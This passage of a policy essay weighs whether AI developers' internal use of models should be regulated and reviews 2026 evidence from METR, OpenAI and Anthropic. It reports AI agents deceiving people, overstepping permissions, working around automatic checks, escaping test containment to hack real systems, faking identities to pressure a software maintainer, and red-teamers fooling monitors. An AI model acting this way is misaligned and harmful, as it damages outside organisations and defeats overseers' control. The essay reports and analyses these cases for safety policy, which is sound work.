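Delaying release also leaves the public and the government understanding less about what AI can do, prevents outside researchers from studying the best models, and gives a few people in one company capabilities that nobody else has. Giving the model to selected outsiders would only partly solve these problems. The post's main example is Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Staff got the first version on 24 February 2026, and the public still did not have it four months later. The post's author did not think Mythos posed a significant risk of global catastrophe and would have released it soon after training.

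The post concedes that holding a model back probably reduces the near-term risk that someone uses it for a bioweapon or a cyberattack. Over one to five years the effect is less clear, because release also helps defenders and shows people what threats they face. The author guesses that early release is better in the long run, since a sudden jump in what the public can use would itself be dangerous.

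The author thinks faster AI research may be the biggest downside of early release. Rivals can use a released model in their own research, or train their models on its outputs, which brings dangerous capabilities sooner and shrinks the leader's advantage. A company could try to block such uses. The author also acknowledges that delaying a release might be a first step towards delaying internal use, and is "far from confident" that rules delaying release do net harm.

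The post lists California's SB 53 among those rules because it requires a report before release. But the law also imposes duties on internal use, which the post leaves out, so SB 53 is a poor example. Liability is a better example, because a company that fears lawsuits has a strong reason to keep a risky model from customers but much less reason to keep it from its own researchers, whose work causes no direct harm to anyone who could sue.

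The post does not oppose testing itself. A company that followed all of METR's advice would test and secure the model before most staff used it, so a bad result would slow internal use as well as release. But release testing is the part of the advice that companies already carry out and that customers and journalists can see, so a company under pressure could easily keep it and neglect the rest.

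### Releasing models before using them for research

Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public* (November 2026), proposes a law that would limit companies to publicly released models for their internal research and development. He argues that the rule is clear, would not badly hurt companies' revenue, and would let the United States keep its lead over China. If AI research is going to accelerate dramatically, he would like the public to at least be able to see it.

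A week later, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a similar proposal in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026). He builds on Amodei's waiting period by requiring that the model be in public use during it. The public would have to have been using a model for at least 90 days before it could help build its successor. Companies could still take time to add safeguards before release, and the public version could refuse to do advanced AI research, so that foreign rivals would not benefit.

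Patel expects the gap to grow without such a rule. A release requires safeguards, legal work, cloud partners and extra training in skills such as slide design, none of which helps a company build its next model. If models start to replace whole occupations, each release will also anger people. A company that expects to earn far more by reaching superintelligence first may decide that selling its best current model isn't worth the trouble.

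Patel responds to the objection that some models may be too dangerous to release. He argues that a company that cannot trust its safeguards in public use should not trust them in AI research either. He compares the present arrangement to keeping a dangerous dog away from the park by leaving it at home with a baby, because a failure in AI research could corrupt every later model.

Patel's argument is persuasive about models with bad goals but less persuasive about misuse. Patel says the problems a company must solve before release are a subset of those it must solve before letting the model build its successor. But a public model is available to millions of strangers and has to withstand determined attempts by any of them to get help with a weapon, while an internal model may be used by only a few hundred vetted employees whose every request the company logs. A model could therefore be well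 behaved and still unsafe to offer to everyone. For such a model, the rule would either stop research that might be reasonably safe or push the company to release the model too early.

It is also unclear which version counts as released. In Patel's example, Anthropic could use Mythos for research only if Fable were available to the public, so he accepts that staff may have a less restricted version than customers. That is sensible, but a company could then release a heavily limited version and claim to have complied. The rule would need a test of how similar the two versions must be.

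Public use would address part of METR's complaint about secrecy, because people would know roughly what the company's researchers had. It would not address theft. Tests before staff use would still be needed, because Patel's rule would let employees use an unreleased model for anything except building its successor.

*Could internal model transparency tame the AI race* offers a variant in which a company that uses a model internally must also serve it to researchers at other companies. This would reduce the advantage of keeping a model secret without giving the model to everyone. But it would also speed up the other companies, which the AI Futures post treats as the most serious drawback.

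### Leaving development alone

The opposite view is that the law should govern what people do with AI, or what companies sell, but not how developers build it. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay on the site of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, makes the best argument for this view. It describes AI models as general-purpose computing devices. Nobody can guarantee that such a device will never do harm, just as nobody can build a computer that is incapable of sending a blackmail threat. If the law requires a guarantee, developers can meet it only by keeping the full model and selling the public a restricted service. The few people with the full model then have something "vastly more powerful" than what everyone else has.

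On this view, rules on AI development create the concentration of power they are supposed to prevent. It is better to punish blackmail and to set standards for particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, where a regulator can define safe behaviour. The tight security METR demands could make the concentration worse, because it would also keep model weights from independent researchers and small firms.

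Doubts about early testing also lend the position some support. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* points out that developers of complex models struggle to anticipate all the conditions in which people will use them. It cites a sepsis prediction tool from the health software company Epic that had seemed highly accurate in internal checks. If a developer can misjudge a narrow medical tool, a laboratory test of a general-purpose model may be a poor guide to the harm it will do. The essay uses the example to explain why safety-critical industries adopt AI slowly, not to argue that the law should ignore development.

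METR has not answered this position directly, but its argument about externalities suggests a reply. Rules on sale cannot prevent harm that happens before a sale. Rules on use do cover a thief or a rogue employee, since criminal law already forbids them to build a bioweapon, but these rules work by threatening punishment afterwards. That threat would do little to deter a foreign intelligence service and would not deter an AI agent that has copied itself to another computer. A blackmailer with a laptop also harms a limited number of people, whereas METR is worried about models that could help someone build an advanced bioweapon, and punishing that person afterwards would do little to make up for the harm.

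This reply is strongest for theft and runaway agents, and weaker for misuse by employees, whom authorities can identify and who have careers to lose. It also does not justify burdening the many developers whose models could not cause such harm. METR therefore needs a threshold, but its essay refers only to "powerful AIs".

Liability, which makes companies pay for the damage they cause, is another way to leave development mostly alone. Amodei wants to keep existing liability but argues that it cannot ensure safety without regulation. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees on this point, although he finds Anthropic's safety efforts badly inadequate. He writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that the incentives "do not line up". A company cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth, so the threat of a lawsuit will not make it as careful as the public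 would want.

Jeremy Howard, who co-founded fast.ai, opposes a slowdown but also objects to secret internal use. In a June 2026 thread quoted by Willison (2026), he complained that Anthropic was using its best model for frontier research while saying it would sabotage others who tried the same. Howard wants to open up AI self-improvement to as many people as possible. But he argued that a company that says the field should slow down, and has the best model, should keep its own staff from using it.

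## What has happened inside AI companies since

Much of this disagreement depends on facts that few outsiders could check in January 2025: whether models cause trouble before release, whether earlier tests would catch it, whether progress is slow enough for quarterly reports, and how far the models available to the public lag behind internal ones. METR and the companies published a good deal of evidence in 2026, nearly all of it about misbehaving models. That evidence has little bearing on stolen weights or misuse by employees, so it is relevant to only part of METR's argument.

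### Rogue agents at four companies

For its Frontier Risk Report, METR assessed the AI agents in use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. The companies gave METR access to their best internal models and shared private information about what the models could do, how fast they were improving, and how staff used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company and agreed with the company on which confidential information could be published. It then wrote the public report, which the companies had no right to approve.

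In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR examined whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment. It concluded that they plausibly had all three for a small deployment, but could not have made it highly robust. It also judged that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down.

METR assessed the agents' means, or capabilities, with six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. Agents could finish software projects that take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent, which an agent would need to stay hidden.

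As for motive, agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their permissions to finish, or appear to finish, the work. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power. An agent that breaks rules to complete a task might start extra copies of itself if that helped, but it would have little reason to keep them running afterwards.

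Opportunity depends mostly on monitoring. The best models still had to reason in ordinary language to do hard tasks, so a monitor that reads their reasoning is likely to notice a plot. The companies' monitors had caught many cases of harmful behaviour, though their quality varied. The METR researcher who worked inside Anthropic, playing a malicious model, disabled or fooled monitors with modest effort, but could plan in private. Monitors with access to the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately, so METR thinks current models would find it very hard to do the same.

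METR later ran a three-week exercise at OpenAI with Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI control. They found vulnerabilities in the system that monitored OpenAI's internal agents up to 21 July, according to a summary published alongside Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities that affected live systems, but METR has not verified this.

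The Frontier Risk Report supports METR's claim that danger can arise before release, but it is a judgement about what agents could have done, not a record of a rogue deployment. METR also had a stake in the answer because it had made the argument a year earlier. Under the terms of the exercise, any company could have withdrawn before approving the release of its information, and readers would never have known that it took part. Companies could also redact or anonymise private details, and METR disclosed such changes only when it thought the missing material was highly relevant. METR left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions. If these terms distorted the result, they probably made the companies look safer than they were.

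METR did not set out to study theft or rogue employees in this exercise, but a misbehaving model can make theft easier. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in September that an internal model had published a researcher's access token for GitHub, a site where programmers share code, while trying to cheat on a theorem-proving task. A thief could use a leaked token even though the model was not trying to help one.

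### Failures that OpenAI's tests missed

The model that OpenAI withdrew from its staff in 2026 was designed to work alone for very long periods, and it had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a famous geometry problem posed by Paul Erdős. It often kept trying when it met a barrier, whereas earlier models usually gave up.

In one exercise, the model had to improve the training of a small language model for a public benchmark. OpenAI told it to post the results only to the company's Slack. But the benchmark's instructions called for a public submission, and the model spent an hour finding a way past its own restrictions to make one. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the new method and later used it in record-setting entries. In another case, the model tried to get other systems' private solutions to a problem. When an automatic check blocked it,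 the model worked around the check and told the user it had done so.

OpenAI had built many of its controls to judge one action at a time. A model working for hours or days can take a series of steps that each look acceptable but lead to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI's new monitor reviews the whole series and can pause the work. The company also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and trained this model to remember them better.

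To check the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. This is encouraging, but the evidence is weak because OpenAI tested the safeguards on the kinds of failure that had prompted them, and a model does not always repeat its behaviour in a replay. OpenAI also reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored limited access.

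OpenAI found these failures through limited, monitored use, which METR's minimum allows but annawang's fixed wait would not. Under that wait, OpenAI would have had to make its tests much more like real work to find the same problems.

### When the test is the danger

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic began reviewing its own cybersecurity tests two days later. Moyo (2026), in *Claude AI breaches three firms during tests*, reports that Anthropic went through more than 141,000 test runs and found that three of its models (Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model) had broken into the live systems of three organisations. Anthropic and an outside partner, Irregular, had given the models capture-the-flag exercises, which are practice break-ins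 with a hidden target.

*5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) describes three incidents in which models affected real systems during testing. One model got into a production database, another published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded, and a third scanned about 9,000 targets. Three incidents in 141,000 runs is about one in 47,000, but companies run so many tests that even rare failures will happen. The incidents went back to April, so the earliest went undiscovered for about three months.

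Horne (2026) explains in *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* that Anthropic called its case a containment failure and distinguished it from OpenAI's. OpenAI's models had escaped by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, whereas Anthropic's had internet access by mistake, in environments they had been told were sealed. The distinction made little difference to the three organisations, but it matters for judging the models, because a model that has been told it is in a practice environment has some excuse for attacking what it finds there. Anthropic still said that Claude's behaviour fell short of ideal.

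A test by the UK government's AI Security Institute also went wrong. Anthropic says that during the test, Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. According to Bot Mutiny, the institute says its investigations have found no evidence of real-world harm.

Then, on 20 September, an OpenAI research model got out of a restricted training environment and contacted an outside chatbot while trying to answer a research question. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot. The harm seems to have been slight, but the incident is a clear example of a model acting outside its limits during training, a risk METR had described without examples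 in January 2025.

OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August after the Hugging Face incident, and later paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It decided not to resume training the model that had escaped and planned a new training run with better alignment. In November it said that a central system could now stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

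OpenAI also moved frontier training and evaluation offline and had its strongest models attack the new containment. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, the models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines (simulated computers that keep a program away from the real one), reach the internet, and communicate between tasks that should have been isolated.

All this complicates METR's proposal that companies test for dangerous capabilities earlier. In a cybersecurity test, testers instruct a model to attack a target, so if containment fails, the model can attack systems outside the test. Earlier testing can increase this risk because, as OpenAI notes, models in development may not have finished their safety and alignment training. The outside scrutiny METR also wants adds to the risk, since containment can fail at each outside tester too.

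Companies still need to test a model before internal use. Otherwise they would discover what it could do only after giving it to staff, along with access to real code and real computers. But the tests can be hazardous too, so a company needs secure test environments, working monitors and a reliable off switch before the first dangerous-capability evaluation. METR's essay recommends monitoring and control for internal use but doesn't treat the tests themselves as a hazard, which looked like an important omission by the end of 2026.

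### Progress between reports

Supporters of quarterly reports accept that a quarterly schedule suits only an ordinary pace of progress. METR's November study of Anthropic gives the best public estimate of the actual pace. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

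METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year before, leaving out the uncertainty and the limit to well-specified tasks.

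The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one. Since October 2025, scores on this index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Bot Mutiny also notes that Anthropic's models are nearing the top scores on many of the benchmarks, which makes further progress harder to measure.

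METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the speed-up, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. Even so, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although Anthropic's researchers saw early signs that it soon might.

Anthropic's redactions covered key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Before METR had reached a conclusion, the company also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR as implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. That may be right, but METR cautions in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in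 October 2026* (2026) that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

METR's central estimate poses a problem for quarterly reporting. If progress is twice as fast as before, a six-month safety buffer lasts only three months, which is the time between reports. A company could set a larger buffer, but it would then have to prepare for models that are harder to predict.

Reports can also be out of date or too vague when they appear. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said a higher figure was plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97.

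The difference mattered because Anthropic's policy sets a warning threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to research. A company crosses it by observing or expecting progress at that rate, if AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The public learned this on 5 November, almost four months later. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) judged that Anthropic had crossed it. Cotra works at METR but was giving a personal view and had not seen the redacted evidence. On 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

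METR now considers regular reviews of a whole company much more promising for misalignment than reviews of a single model at its release. This brings METR closer to the supporters of quarterly reports than its essay did. But METR published the Frontier Risk Report on 19 May, nine weeks after the assessment window closed, while predicting that more robust rogue deployments would become substantially more plausible within months.

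Progress can also come in jumps, which an average conceals. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a blog post on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, estimates that the model has a "time horizon" of about 87 hours, up from about 12 for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two months earlier. That is nearly three doublings. The time horizon is METR's measure of the length of task, in the time a person would need, that a model completes half the time. The 87-hour figure is rough because it comes from converting benchmark scores into task lengths. Still, a jump worth eight months of progress would exceed a six-month buffer at once, so a fixed schedule also needs a rule requiring a new assessment whenever a model is much better than the last one.

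### How far behind the public is

The same jump gives a rough measure of the gap between internal and public models. Anthropic's staff got the first version of Mythos during the month that METR studied for its Frontier Risk Report. If that version was about as good as the one Anthropic later announced, staff had a model more than eight months ahead of Opus 4.6, by the blog post's estimate.

Another estimate uses calendar time. At METR's doubled pace, the four-month delay that *Beware delaying public deployment* criticises equals about eight months of progress at the earlier pace. This assumes that Anthropic kept improving its internal models at the average rate and released nothing better than Opus 4.6 in the meantime, so the estimate could easily be too high. Selected partners got access to Mythos during this period through a programme called Project Glasswing.

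OpenAI's model for long tasks followed a different pattern. OpenAI announced the model's mathematical result about two months before its July report, while the model was still available only to a limited group inside the company. Outsiders knew that a powerful model existed and roughly what it could do, but could not study it. This partly answers METR's complaint about secrecy, although the public did not learn about the model's failures until the July report.

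Governments can also cause a gap between the models a company uses internally and those it releases. According to *Beware delaying public deployment*, the US government put export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable and restricted the public release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The export controls may also have limited Anthropic's internal use of Fable, but they did not stop its development.

A wide gap between internal and released models can mislead people about the pace of progress as well as its current level. Adding Anthropic's internal models raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 and makes it hard to argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the underlying rate had not changed. As Mowshowitz points out, someone looking only at released models could argue that. This is good evidence for METR's claim that people need to know about unreleased models to prepare.

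Releasing models sooner would not close the gap completely. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says that companies run their own AIs with something like 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users. The figure is rough, but a company that can run thousands of agents for weeks can do far more with a model than a customer with a subscription. Patel's rule would give the public the researchers' model, or a restricted version of it, but not the computing power to run nearly as many agents.
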